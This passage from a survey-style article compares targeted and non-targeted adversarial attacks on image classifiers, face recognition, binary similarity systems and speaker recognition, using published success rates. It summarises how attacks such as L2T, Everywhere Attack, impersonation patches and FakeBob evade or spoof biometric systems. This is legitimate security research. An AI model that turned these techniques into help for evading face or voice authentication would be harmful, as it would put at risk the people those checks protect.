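The logit attack's success rate falls by 31 points from the second-ranked class to the last, and the cross-entropy attack's falls by 65 points. Cross-entropy beats the logit loss for the second-ranked class but does worse at every other rank in the table. A researcher who tested only easy targets would therefore choose the attack that does worse on harder ones. An attack on the second-ranked class is also close to a non-targeted attack, since most of Jung and colleagues' non-targeted attacks ended in that class.

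*Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar fall with newer methods. With ResNet50 as the surrogate, the logit attack succeeded on 38.6% of random targets and 25.8% of least likely ones, averaged over four hidden networks. For CFM, an attack that mixes internal features of other images into the optimisation, the rates were 60.9% and 47.9%. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, most attacks did slightly better on the least likely targets, but all rates except CFM's were below 4%, too low for the difference to mean much.

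### The same methods under both goals

Wang and colleagues' benchmark of February 2026 covers more than a hundred transfer attacks, and it includes several methods under both goals. It uses 1,000 images and an L∞ budget of 16/255, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate unless stated otherwise. The published averages cover 13 models: ResNet-50 itself, seven other undefended networks and five defences. The last two columns below leave out ResNet-50 and the defences:

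| Method | Non-targeted, published average | Targeted, published average | Non-targeted, seven other networks | Targeted, seven other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 76.4% | 56.6% | 85.5% | 77.6% |
| DeCoWA | 74.4% | 23.8% | 81.8% | 25.9% |
| BSR | 74.0% | 23.6% | 84.5% | 27.0% |
| STM | 73.0% | 17.6% | 79.3% | 15.1% |
| OPS | 91.2% | 37.7% | 96.5% | 23.7% |
| BFA | 71.6% | 4.3% | 80.7% | 3.7% |

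The first five methods calculate gradients on altered versions of the image. DeCoWA warps it, BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of it, STM mixes in restyled copies, and OPS combines transformations with random perturbations. L2T learns which combination of transformations to use at each step. BFA instead disrupts the internal features that the surrogate uses to recognise the object.

A method's non-targeted success rate poorly predicts its targeted success rate. L2T, DeCoWA and BFA are within five points of one another on the non-targeted average but more than 50 points apart on the targeted one. Most of BFA's failures happen before any transfer, because it reaches the target on only 24.8% of images even on ResNet-50. Its targeted average of 4.3% is evidence that disrupting features is a poor way to produce a chosen label, but much weaker evidence about whether such labels transfer.

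Counting the surrogate in the average favours weak targeted attacks. An attack built on ResNet-50 that always worked there and never on any other model would still score 7.7%. The effect is larger for attacks built on several networks. The targeted version of the benchmark's basic four-network attack, which follows Liu and colleagues, averages 26.2%, nearly all of it from the four networks it was built on. On the four vision transformers, which were not surrogates, it averages 0.6%, while the non-targeted version averages 54.4%.

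The targeted attacks also ran for 300 steps and the non-targeted ones for only 10, so the attacks in the table differ in procedure as well as goal. On Visformer, one of the transformers, L2T's targeted success rate is 93.6% and its non-targeted rate is 88.0%. The targeted rate can be higher because each rate comes from a different set of adversarial examples. The targeted set must have caused errors on at least 93.6% of images, so it would also have been the better non-targeted attack. The longer run may explain this, or aiming at one class may have helped, as it did for some of Tariolle and Yger's random searches. A non-targeted run of 300 steps would distinguish between these explanations, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

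Defences widen the gap between targeted and non-targeted success rates for most methods. L2T's targeted success rate is 0.2% on an adversarially trained network and zero on one that uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and uses the majority label. Its non-targeted rates on the same networks are 48.6% and 39.6%, although part of that is probably images the defended models misclassify anyway. In Wang and colleagues' results, OPS reaches the target on 36% to 70% of images across the five defences, more than on most of the undefended networks. This contradicts their conclusion that all the targeted attacks of this type do poorly against defences. L2T was not designed specifically for targeted use, but its average targeted success rate of 56.6% is well above the 41.3% of Everywhere Attack, which was designed for that use and which they call the best of this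 type.

### Why a chosen label transfers less well

The leading explanation is that the small changes that make an image look less like its true class are largely the same across networks, while those that make it look like a particular other class vary much more. In the bird photograph, again, the hidden network's logits are 5 for robin, 3 for finch and 1 for jay. If a transferred perturbation lowers robin by 3 and leaves the others alone, the label becomes finch. The non-targeted attack has succeeded, but one targeting jay has failed, and lowering robin further will not help. Jay has to gain more than 2 on finch, so the perturbation must contain something that also counts as a sign of a jay on this network.

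This account fits the drop in success as the target class ranks lower. Weakening the true class is often enough to make the model predict the second-ranked class, but making it predict a class ranked near the bottom takes a lot of evidence for that class.

In Zhao and colleagues' view, a non-targeted attack can rely on faint patterns that networks use and people don't notice, while targeted transfer needs more robust features that many networks learn and people can also recognise. When they started from random noise and set no limit on the perturbation, the resulting images contained visible traces of the target class. DenseNet121 assigned the target label to 84.1% of the images made on ResNet50 with the logit loss, and VGG16 to 74.2%. These results don't prove that perturbations limited to 16/255 work in the same way.

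Zeng and colleagues add that different models tend to rely on the same parts of an image to recognise its true class, but on different parts to recognise the target class. For the target class, the regions that mattered to VGG16, the surrogate, covered on average only 38% of those that mattered to ResNet50 and 25% of those that mattered to Inception v3. In effect, the attack placed signs of the target in regions that the hidden network didn't rely on to recognise it.

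Everywhere Attack tries to place features of the target class all over the image. At each step it divides the image into 16 blocks, picks nine at random, pads each one to the size of a full image, and attacks them together with the whole image. Coverage rose to 65% for ResNet50 and 50% for Inception v3. Averaged over four hidden networks, the success rate of the logit attack from ResNet50 rose from 38.6% to 49.7%, and that of the cross-entropy attack from VGG16 rose from 0.2% to 10.2%. The improvement is consistent with the paper's explanation but isn't a clean test of it, because an attack that spreads over the whole image will raise this coverage measure almost by definition, and each step processes ten images instead of one.

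### Surrogates with a little robustness

If targeted transfer depends on shared features, a surrogate that relies on more of them should produce better examples. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested this by changing the surrogate and keeping the attack the same. They used versions of ResNet50 that had gone through adversarial training with different L2 budgets. A small training budget makes a network resist only very small perturbations. The attack was the 300-step logit attack with an L∞ budget of 16/255 and random targets:

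| Hidden network | Ordinary surrogate | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Inception v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

With an ordinary ResNet50 as the surrogate, the attack almost never worked on ViT, which is a transformer, or on CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions instead of sorting them into ImageNet classes. A slightly robust surrogate raised the success rate on ViT more than eightfold.

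Springer and colleagues then checked whether these surrogates share more features with the hidden networks. They altered one photograph until the surrogate's last internal layer responded to it as it did to a different photograph, and measured how similar the hidden network's responses to the two images were. On a scale where 1 means identical in direction, the average similarity on VGG16 rose from 0.33 with an ordinary surrogate to 0.53 with a training budget of 0.1, then fell back to 0.33 with a budget of 5. On ViT it rose from 0.07 to 0.20, then fell to 0.09. Similarity and targeted transfer both peaked at about the same training budgets. The researchers suggest that very robust networks ignore many of the fragile features that ordinary networks use.

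This is the strongest evidence for the shared-feature account because it measures the features separately from the labels. It also limits the account, because slightly robust surrogates improved non-targeted transfer to the convolutional networks as well. Shared features therefore matter for both goals, which differ in how much feature sharing they require.

Later results also show that a more robust surrogate does not always produce attacks that transfer better. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) measures non-targeted transfer by how much accuracy the hidden model loses. Against undefended ImageNet models, attacks made on undefended surrogates reduced accuracy by about 25 percentage points more than attacks made on defended ones. Against defended models, attacks made on defended surrogates did better by only 1.7 points. These surrogates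 had full defences, so they were probably much more robust than is useful for attacking ordinary networks.

Zeng and colleagues used a ResNet50 surrogate adversarially trained with a much smaller perturbation budget, 0.01. The logit attack's average success rate rose from 38.6% to 46.0% over hidden networks that included Inception v3, DenseNet121, VGG16 and the transformer Swin. On Swin the rate rose from 13.4% to 23.2%, but on VGG16 it fell from 61.9% to 55.9%. A little robustness in the surrogate seems to help most when the hidden network is very different from it.

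### Generators that learn the target class

An attacker can also learn what the target class looks like from real examples. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021) describes training a separate generator, a network that takes a photograph and outputs a perturbation within the budget, for each target class. The training used 50,000 ordinary photographs and 1,300 images of the target class. Each generator learned to make the surrogate respond to perturbed photographs as it did to real target images. It also learned to make the similarities among the responses to perturbed photographs match those among the responses to target images. The generators were not trained directly to make the surrogate output the target label.

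Naseer and colleagues argued that other attacks transfer badly because they depend on the surrogate's class boundaries, which differ between models. With VGG19 as the surrogate, one version of their method had a targeted success rate of 45.5% on DenseNet121 and 42.9% on ResNet50. The best earlier generators achieved about 16% on each, and the best attack that optimised each photograph separately achieved 4.6% and 3.2%.

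That large advantage over optimising each photograph separately did not last. Zhao and colleagues compared the generators with their own 300-step logit attack on ten target classes:

| L∞ budget | Attack | ResNet50 to DenseNet121 | ResNet50 to VGG16 | Four ResNets to DenseNet121 | Four ResNets to VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | Generator | 79.6% | 78.6% | 92.9% | 89.6% |
| 16/255 | Logit | 75.9% | 72.5% | 99.4% | 97.7% |
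| 8/255 | Generator | 37.5% | 46.7% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| 8/255 | Logit | 44.5% | 46.8% | 92.6% | 87.0% |

The generators did slightly better than the logit attack with one surrogate and the larger budget. With four surrogates or half the budget, the logit attack matched or beat them, often by a wide margin. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the generators produce patterns of the target class that need a large budget to work. Their results also suggest that several surrogates can replace the target-class images. A pattern that raises the target's score on four networks at once is likely to raise it on other networks too.

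Neither approach is consistently ahead in recent comparisons. In Zeng and colleagues' tests on ten targets, the 2021 generators averaged 59.8%, compared with 53.9% for the logit attack with Everywhere Attack and 75.5% for CFM with Everywhere Attack. In the 2026 benchmark, the same type of generator averages 36.6% on the seven undefended networks other than the surrogate. M3D, which trains a generator against two networks and reduces the disagreement between them, averages 61.9%. L2T averages 77.6% without using any images of the target class. The surrogate evidently already contains enough information about the target, and the difficulty is extracting the part that other networks share.

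A trained generator needs only one forward pass for each new photograph, but each generator of the 2021 kind covers only one target class and one surrogate. Covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes with four surrogates would therefore take 4,000 generators, as Zeng and colleagues point out.

### Generating a whole new picture

Some recent attacks drop the limit on perturbation size and generate a new picture of the same object, often changing its pose and background. Even so, the target label rarely transfers to other models. In *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025), such an attack produced the target label in 85.5% of attempts on its surrogate, a vision transformer, but in only 0.6% to 1.4% of attempts on five other undefended networks.

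Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, started from a version of this attack and added a second, less prominent object to the picture. They varied how much that object looked like the target class. They used 600 pairs of subject and target, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and counted a transfer as successful if the target was among the hidden network's top five labels. With their simplest way of adding the object, the results were:

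| Second object in the picture | Average targeted transfer, top five labels |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Somewhat similar to the target | 7.2% |
| The same, with some features of the target | 15.2% |
| The target itself | 34.2% |

The shared-feature account predicts this pattern, but only one method of adding the object showed the gradual rise. Two other methods reached 52.1% and 55.1% when the object was the target itself, yet adding just some of the target's features made almost no difference. Jiang and colleagues note that with these two methods the intended features often failed to appear in the picture.

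The highest rates are also hard to count as successful attacks. Although human judges nearly always named the original subject as the main content, a network that lists an ambulance among its top five labels is correct if there is an ambulance in the background. The two middle rows are better evidence because the added object was not the target, and in those rows the chosen label transferred in fewer than one case in six.

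## Face recognition experiments

On face recognition systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person, impersonating someone can take a smaller perturbation than avoiding recognition. The subset argument, which relies on every targeted success also being a non-targeted one, doesn't hold for these systems.

### How a face system compares photographs

A face recognition network converts each photograph into a vector called an embedding, typically a few hundred numbers long. Training pulls the vectors of one person's photographs together and pushes those of different people apart. To compare two photographs, the system usually computes the cosine similarity of their vectors a and b:

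cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Some attacks instead scale both vectors to length 1 and use the squared distance between them. That distance equals 2 − 2 cos(a, b), so reducing it is the same as raising the cosine similarity.

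In verification, the system accepts two photographs as showing the same person if their similarity reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more genuine pairs (two photographs of one person), and lowering it accepts more impostor pairs (one photograph each of two different people). An operator might set the threshold so that only one impostor pair in 1,000 reaches it.

In identification, the system compares a photograph with a gallery of enrolled people and returns the most similar person. It may return no match if nobody in the gallery meets a similarity threshold.

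### Why verification is an exception

When an identification system returns the person the attacker chose to impersonate, it has also failed to return the right person, so every successful impersonation is also a misidentification. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025), which attacks face identification with near-infrared cameras, counts dodging as successful if the true person is no longer the system's first choice, and impersonation as successful if the target is the first choice.

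In verification, dodging must lower the similarity of a genuine pair below the threshold, and impersonation must raise the similarity of an impostor pair above it. These are separate comparisons, even if the attacker uses one altered photograph for both. Suppose the threshold is 0.35, and the altered photograph has a similarity of 0.55 to another photograph of the attacker and 0.40 to a photograph of the target. The system accepts it as either person, so impersonation succeeds and dodging fails. An identification system would return the attacker, because 0.55 is higher than 0.40, so both goals would fail.

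Which goal is easier in verification depends partly on the threshold. Take a genuine pair with a similarity of 0.70 and an impostor pair with a similarity of 0.05:

| Threshold | Fall needed to dodge | Rise needed to impersonate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The two changes always add up to 0.65, so moving the threshold makes one goal harder by as much as it makes the other easier. The changes are equal at a threshold of 0.375. A bank that raises its threshold to keep impostors out also makes it easier for a customer to go unrecognised.

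At a similarity threshold of 0.35, dodging has to turn the vector by about 24 degrees and impersonation by about 18, a wider difference than the required similarity changes of 0.35 and 0.30 suggest. The number of pixels that must change to turn the vector that far depends on the network and the photograph, so only an experiment can show which goal needs the larger perturbation.

*Breaking High Confidence* (2026) tests impersonation at strict thresholds by reconstructing a face whose vector is close to the target's. The network matches some of the resulting faces to the target with high similarity, even though they don't look like the same person to a human.

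### The smallest perturbation for each goal

Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, measured targeted and non-targeted attacks on both face verification and face identification. They attacked SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace, three leading networks of the time, using only the models' output decisions.

Like the Boundary Attack, their attack combines random changes with small moves towards the original photograph. It draws the random changes on a coarse grid of 45 by 45 points, keeps one in twenty of them and enlarges the pattern to the photograph's 112 by 112 pixels. It makes larger and more frequent changes at the points where earlier changes worked. After 5,000 queries, the mean squared error of its perturbations was roughly one thirtieth of the next best attack's.

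Mean squared error is the average squared change per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. An error of 10 millionths corresponds to a typical change of about 0.8 brightness levels out of 255. The table gives the mean error in millionths after 100,000 queries, first for dodging and then for impersonation. LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild) and MegaFace are face photograph collections.

| Task and photographs | SphereFace | CosFace | ArcFace |
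|---|---|---|---|
| Identification, LFW | 9.9 / 23 | 7.5 / 15 | 16 / 26 |
| Identification, MegaFace | 18 / 26 | 12 / 17 | 22 / 32 |
| Verification, LFW | 13 / 12 | 11 / 5.3 | 16 / 12 |
| Verification, MegaFace | 16 / 16 | 13 / 7.6 | 18 / 16 |

In identification, impersonation needed a larger perturbation than the non-targeted attack on all three networks, as expected from the subset argument. The gallery held 500 people, and the researchers chose each target at random. Converted to L2 norms by taking square roots, the errors were about 1.2 to 1.5 times as large for impersonation. The difference was greater on ImageNet networks, where random targets needed about 2.3 times the non-targeted perturbation.

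In verification, impersonation never needed a larger perturbation than dodging, and on CosFace it needed about half the squared error. The two goals were closer on SphereFace. Its mean errors on LFW differed by 1, which could be chance, since the standard deviations were 12 and 8.1 over 500 pairs for each goal. The LFW differences for CosFace and ArcFace are about 12 and 6 times their standard errors, which is far too large to be chance.

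### Possible causes of the reversal

For verification, Dong and colleagues tested dodging on 500 genuine pairs and impersonation on 500 impostor pairs, altering different photographs in each set. For identification, they used the same 500 photographs for both goals. The verification comparison would have been cleaner if the genuine and impostor pairs had shared the photographs to be altered, because some photographs may be easier to alter than others whatever the goal.

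Dodging attacks also started from random noise, while impersonation attacks started from the target's photograph. As on MNIST, the starting image can affect the results when there are few queries. In identification on ArcFace, the Boundary Attack had a smaller error for impersonation than for dodging after 5,000 queries, but a larger one after 10,000.

The starting image is unlikely to explain the verification results after 100,000 queries. The identification attacks used the same kinds of starting image, and their results followed the usual order. The researchers also repeated the impersonation attacks from a different photograph of the target, and the errors on the three networks were 11, 4.7 and 11 millionths, close to the original 12, 5.3 and 12.

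They then attacked CosFace verification with projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative white-box attack that doesn't need an image of the target to start from. A binary search for the smallest successful perturbation gave a mean error of 17 millionths for dodging and 8.0 millionths for impersonation. Both figures are larger than the black-box attack's, so PGD hadn't found the minimum, but the ratio of dodging to impersonation error is almost the same for both attacks. The reversal on CosFace therefore doesn't come from the black-box search.

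The most likely reason dodging was harder than impersonation is where CosFace's threshold lies between the similarities of genuine and impostor pairs. Dong and colleagues did not vary the threshold, so their results don't show how far it would have to rise before dodging became easier.

### Attacks on unseen face models

Dodging usually succeeds more often than impersonation when the attacker builds the example on one face model and tries it on another. Byun, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input*, found this even though they gave impersonation twice the perturbation limit (16/255 versus 8/255 in L∞). Their method repeatedly draws the altered photograph on a virtual pillow and renders it from random angles and under random lighting, so the perturbation has to work in all these views. On 500 pairs from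 LFW and three hidden models, their strongest attack succeeded at dodging on 85.2% to 99.4% of pairs and at impersonation on 63.0% to 84.2%. The gap would probably have been wider with equal limits.

Li and Shao (2025), in *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples*, gave targeted and non-targeted attacks the same perturbation budget of 8/255 and the same 10 iterations. They used 3,000 pairs from LFW, divided 12 face models into three groups of four, and tested examples built on each model against the other three in its group. Many of the models were older than the attack, including FaceNet, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace, which date from 2015 to 2019.

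These are success rates for a standard attack with momentum, averaged over the 12 combinations of surrogate and hidden model in each group:

| Models in the group | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Different architectures and training losses | 70.2% | 48.3% |
| Different architectures, same training loss | 83.2% | 76.6% |
| Same architecture, different training losses | 96.1% | 80.8% |

Dodging had a higher success rate than impersonation in 32 of the 36 combinations. Both attacks transferred worst between models that shared neither an architecture nor a training loss, and the gap between their success rates was also widest between those models. On ImageNet, too, targeted attacks transferred less well than non-targeted ones, particularly to a very different network.

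Li and Shao's explanation is that face models rely on different parts of the face, so an attack tends to damage only the features that its surrogate uses. Their method first adds a little noise to the photograph in several steps, which shifts the surrogate's attention to other parts of the face. It then sums the importance of each feature over these steps and attacks all the important ones together. When attacks made on FaceNet were tested on ArcFace, this raised the success rate from 45.4% to 53.2% for dodging and from 23.9% to 31.9% for impersonation. The two gains are almost equal, so the gap between dodging and impersonation stayed at about 21 percentage points.

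The order of the two goals can also depend on the budget. With MobileFace as the surrogate and the standard momentum attack, the results were:

| Hidden model | Budget | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 4/255 | 40.4% | 38.0% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 8/255 | 89.5% | 78.5% |
| ResNet50 | 4/255 | 31.3% | 42.6% |
| ResNet50 | 8/255 | 89.4% | 82.3% |
| ShuffleNet-V1 | 4/255 | 44.2% | 70.5% |
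| ShuffleNet-V1 | 8/255 | 93.4% | 96.3% |

On ResNet50, impersonation is easier than dodging at the smaller budget, but harder at the larger one. On ShuffleNet-V1, impersonation is easier at both budgets. A relatively low similarity threshold on that model could explain this, because impersonation would then need a smaller rise in similarity and dodging would need a larger fall.

Using three surrogates at once did not remove these exceptions. At 4/255, the success rates on ShuffleNet-V1 were 58.1% for dodging and 77.6% for impersonation. On one version of CosFace, they were 61.2% and 81.7%. Dodging had a higher success rate than impersonation on three of the other four hidden models, by 1 to 7 percentage points, and the two rates were nearly equal on the fourth, MobileNet-V2.

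The results on MobileFace, the surrogate model, are closer to those of Dong and colleagues. At 4/255, a version of the attack that also resizes the photograph at random succeeded for 92.0% of dodging pairs and 99.9% of impersonation pairs. So impersonation may need a smaller perturbation than dodging when the attacker has the model, even if it transfers less reliably to most other models. At 8/255, the difference is no longer visible because both reached 100%.

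### Matching the target without losing one's own identity

Someone impersonating another person may also want to avoid being recognised as themselves. In *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary impersonation attacks achieve both. They built examples with seven attack methods on each of three face models, using an L∞ budget of 10/255. They set each model's threshold so that one impostor pair in 1,000 would reach it.

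Depending on the method, model and photographs, 48.5% to 99.8% of the examples also succeeded at dodging on the surrogate, compared with 0% to 18.2% on unseen models. These percentages include examples that failed to impersonate anyone on the unseen model. One method built on MobileFace succeeded at impersonation in an average of 25.6% of attempts on unseen models, and at dodging in 10.2%. Even if every example that dodged also impersonated its target, about 60% of the successful impersonations would still have left the attacker recognisable.

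Zhou and colleagues explain this with two decision boundaries, one around the attacker's identity and one around the target's. The photograph stops matching the attacker when it leaves the first region and starts matching the target when it enters the second. Some images lie inside both regions and match both people. An attack with full access to the model can push the photograph out of the attacker's region and into the target's. On an unseen model the boundaries lie in slightly different places, so an example that only just reaches the target's region may still be inside the attacker's.

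Their definition of dodging is also stricter than the one in Dong and colleagues' experiments. It compares the altered photograph with the original, so the similarity starts at 1. With a threshold of 0.35, it would have to fall by 0.65, compared with 0.35 for the genuine pair in the earlier example. This choice probably explains part of the very low dodging rate. A camera or database would normally supply a different photograph of the attacker.

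Adding a dodging term to the loss, to optimise for both goals at once, helps a little, but the terms conflict, and giving more weight to one makes the other goal less successful. Zhou and colleagues therefore add two stages. The first removes the smallest changes in the perturbation, which contribute least to the result, and the second fills their places with changes that favour dodging.

In one test, cancelling the smallest 20% of the changes lowered the average impersonation rate only from 26.0% to 25.4%, whereas cancelling a random 20% lowered it to 15.1%. The full method gave these results with MobileFace as the surrogate:

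| Attack | Dodging on IR152 | Dodging on FaceNet | Average impersonation on unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation only | 2.2% | 18.2% | 25.6% |
| Both goals in one loss | 3.9% | 26.5% | 26.0% |
| Both goals, then pruning and refilling | 7.3% | 36.4% | 26.6% |

Dodging improved considerably without any loss of impersonation, but most examples still failed to dodge.

*AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) adds a patch to a face to make it match a target. On FaceNet, the patch raised the average similarity to the target from 18% to 48%, but lowered the similarity to the person's own face only from 75% to 69%. On average, patched faces were therefore still much closer to their owners than to the target. Similarity to the target passed the required threshold in 27% of trials.

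On a ResNet50 face model, the success rate was 54%, although the average similarity to the target rose only from 66% to 77%. This model already gave strangers high similarities, 68% for a randomly chosen person, so a small rise could be enough for an attack to succeed. The patched faces were about as similar to the target as to their owners (76%).

The difference between targeted and non-targeted goals also matters for tools that alter photographs to protect people from face recognition. Several of these tools make a photograph match someone else, assuming it will then no longer match the person it shows. *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025) finds that such methods protect privacy only weakly when tested on whether the system still recognises the original person. It argues for optimising dodging directly, which also keeps users from choosing whom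 the system mistakes them for.

### The same problem in software

Systems that compare compiled programs also use similarity scores and thresholds. In *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems*, Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues (2023) attacked three such systems, which judge whether two pieces of machine code come from the same source code. The non-targeted goal was to make a function look unlike its original version, as dodging does with a face, and the targeted goal was to make it look like a different function. The attack inserted up to 60 instructions that never run, so the program behaved as before.

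The researchers used a separate threshold for each goal. A non-targeted attack had to lower the similarity from 1 to 0.5, and a targeted attack had to raise it to 0.8. They based these thresholds on the systems' ordinary scores, which averaged 0.79 for similar functions and 0.37 for dissimilar ones. One of the systems is called Gemini but has no connection with Google's AI models. With their black-box attack and targets chosen at random, the results were:

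| System | Non-targeted success | Instructions added | Targeted success | Instructions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 53.9% | 11 | 27.5% | 44 |
| GMN | 91.6% | 4 | 59.7% | 28 |
| SAFE | 90.6% | 8 | 60.7% | 25 |

The instruction counts are averages over successful attacks. Targeted and non-targeted attacks started from the same 500 functions, so these results, unlike the face verification results, don't depend on which items the attacker altered.

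The thresholds favoured the non-targeted goal, but they probably don't explain the whole difference. A targeted attack has to raise the similarity of a typical dissimilar pair by 0.43 to reach 0.8, slightly less than the 0.5 drop that a non-targeted attack needs. Adding almost any unusual code may make a function less like its original, but making it resemble a particular function requires the right instructions.

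If both goals had shared a threshold of 0.5, as in face verification, the typical targeted rise would have been only 0.13, and the order might have been different. Capozzi and colleagues varied their thresholds from 0.46 to 0.62 for non-targeted attacks and from 0.74 to 0.88 for targeted ones. The non-targeted goal was easier throughout, but the ranges don't overlap, so they never tested both goals at the same threshold.

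## Voice, fingerprint, iris and other biometric experiments

The subset argument applies again when a system identifies a person by voice, palm or gait, and the non-targeted goal is easier in most experiments. The main exception is palmprint recognition, where targeted attacks often have the higher success rate on networks designed for palms.

### Three speaker-recognition tasks

A speaker recognition system scores how well a recording matches the voice of each enrolled person. What it does with the scores depends on the task:

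- **Verification:** As with faces, the system accepts the recording if its score for one enrolled person reaches a threshold.
- **Closed-set identification:** The system returns the enrolled person with the highest score, even if the voice belongs to a stranger.
- **Open-set identification:** The system returns the person with the highest score if that score reaches a threshold, and otherwise rejects the recording.

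| Task | Whose voice the attacker alters | Non-targeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Anyone's | The opposite decision | The same |
| Closed-set identification | An enrolled person's | Any other enrolled person | The chosen person |
| Open-set identification | An enrolled person's | Any other enrolled person, or rejection | The chosen person |
| Open-set identification | A stranger's | Any enrolled person | The chosen person |

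Suppose a stranger's recording scores 0.9 for Anna, 0.4 for Ben and −0.2 for Carla, and the threshold is 1.45. A non-targeted attack succeeds once Anna's score rises by 0.55. An attack that targets Carla has to raise her score by 1.65 and keep it above the other two. Without the threshold, Carla's score would have to rise by only a little over 1.1 to overtake Anna's.

Targeted and non-targeted attacks both have to reach the acceptance threshold when they start from a stranger's voice, because the correct answer is rejection. If the voice belongs to an enrolled person, rejection is an error, so only a targeted attack has to reach the threshold.

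Not all papers use the terms this way. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, treat targeted and untargeted attacks as identical in verification. *Interpretable Spectrum Transformation Attacks to Speaker Recognition* (2023) instead calls impersonation targeted and dodging untargeted. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *AS2T*, count rejection as a separate target. In their example of when each type of attack is enough, a stranger who wants to switch on a light in a voice-controlled home can pass as any family member, but one who wants to use a device reserved for the parents has to pass as a parent.

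### How audio papers measure distortion

A digital recording is a list of sample values, usually scaled to between −1 and 1. Audio attacks often limit the largest change to any sample, which is an L∞ budget, but papers usually report the result as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(power of the recording ÷ power of the perturbation)

Power here is the average squared sample value. A higher SNR means a smaller perturbation, so the scale runs the opposite way to the norms used for images:

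| SNR | Recording's power ÷ perturbation's power | Perturbation's L2 norm, relative to the recording's |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 10 | 32% |
| 20 dB | 100 | 10% |
| 30 dB | 1,000 | 3.2% |
| 40 dB | 10,000 | 1% |

SNR doesn't measure how audible a perturbation is. *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack* (2025) describes perturbations at about 40 dB as imperceptible. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Generative Network for Speaker Recognition* (2020) uses PESQ, an automatic rating of speech quality, and describes its perturbations at 48.5 dB as noticeable and a little intrusive, even though they have less power relative to the speech.

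Listening tests directly measure whether people can hear a perturbation. Chen, Chen and colleagues played people recordings in which no sample had been changed by more than 0.002, and 20.2% of listeners heard noise, compared with 10.7% for unaltered recordings.

### FakeBob's results for both goals

FakeBob, an attack by Chen, Chen and colleagues, uses only the system's scores and decisions. It estimates gradients from the scores, using 50 queries per iteration. They tested targeted and non-targeted attacks on the newest of their three open-source systems, an x-vector system, which uses a neural network to turn each recording into an embedding. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes the field's move from older statistical models to x-vectors and a later network, ECAPA-TDNN.

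With five enrolled speakers and a maximum change of 0.002 per sample, the results were:

| Task | Goal | Success | Mean iterations | Mean queries | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed set | Non-targeted | 100% | 73 | 3,650 | 29.6 dB |
| Closed set | Targeted | 100% | 117 | 5,850 | 30.1 dB |
| Open set | Non-targeted | 100% | 26 | 1,300 | 31.5 dB |
| Open set | Targeted | 100% | 95 | 4,750 | 32.0 dB |

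Targeted attacks needed 1.6 times as many queries as non-targeted attacks in the closed set and 3.7 times as many in the open set. The different starting points probably explain why the open-set attacks needed fewer iterations. In the closed set, the attacker altered an enrolled person's voice, so another speaker's score had to exceed that person's high score. In the open set, the attacker altered a stranger's voice, and the threshold was low enough for the system to accept 7.7% of strangers' recordings without an attack.

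The targeted perturbations were slightly smaller than the non-targeted ones, but this isn't evidence that targeted attacks need smaller perturbations, because FakeBob searches for any perturbation within the limit, not the smallest one. Its largest steps are half the limit, so two of them can reach it.

The choice of target mattered about as much as whether the attack was targeted or non-targeted. In the open set, targeted attacks averaged 51 iterations when the stranger and the target were of the same gender, and 138 when they were not. A non-targeted attack can move towards whichever enrolled voice is closest, which will often be of the same gender.

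A stricter threshold also makes the attack slower. On an older open-set system, raising the threshold from 1.45 to 1.75 increased the mean number of iterations for targeted attacks from 86 to 125.

### Rejection and transfer

Chen, Chen and colleagues also built targeted examples on one system and tried them on others, with a larger limit of 0.05 per sample. They scored the same examples in two ways: whether the hidden system made any error, and whether it named the target. In the table, GMM and i-vector are the older statistical systems:

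| Surrogate and hidden system | Closed set: any error | Closed set: target | Open set: any error | Open set: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMM to i-vector | 76.9% | 76.9% | 64.0% | 62.0% |
| GMM to x-vector | 38.5% | 28.2% | 42.0% | 34.0% |
| i-vector to GMM | 88.0% | 30.7% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| i-vector to x-vector | 38.7% | 25.3% | 41.7% | 40.0% |

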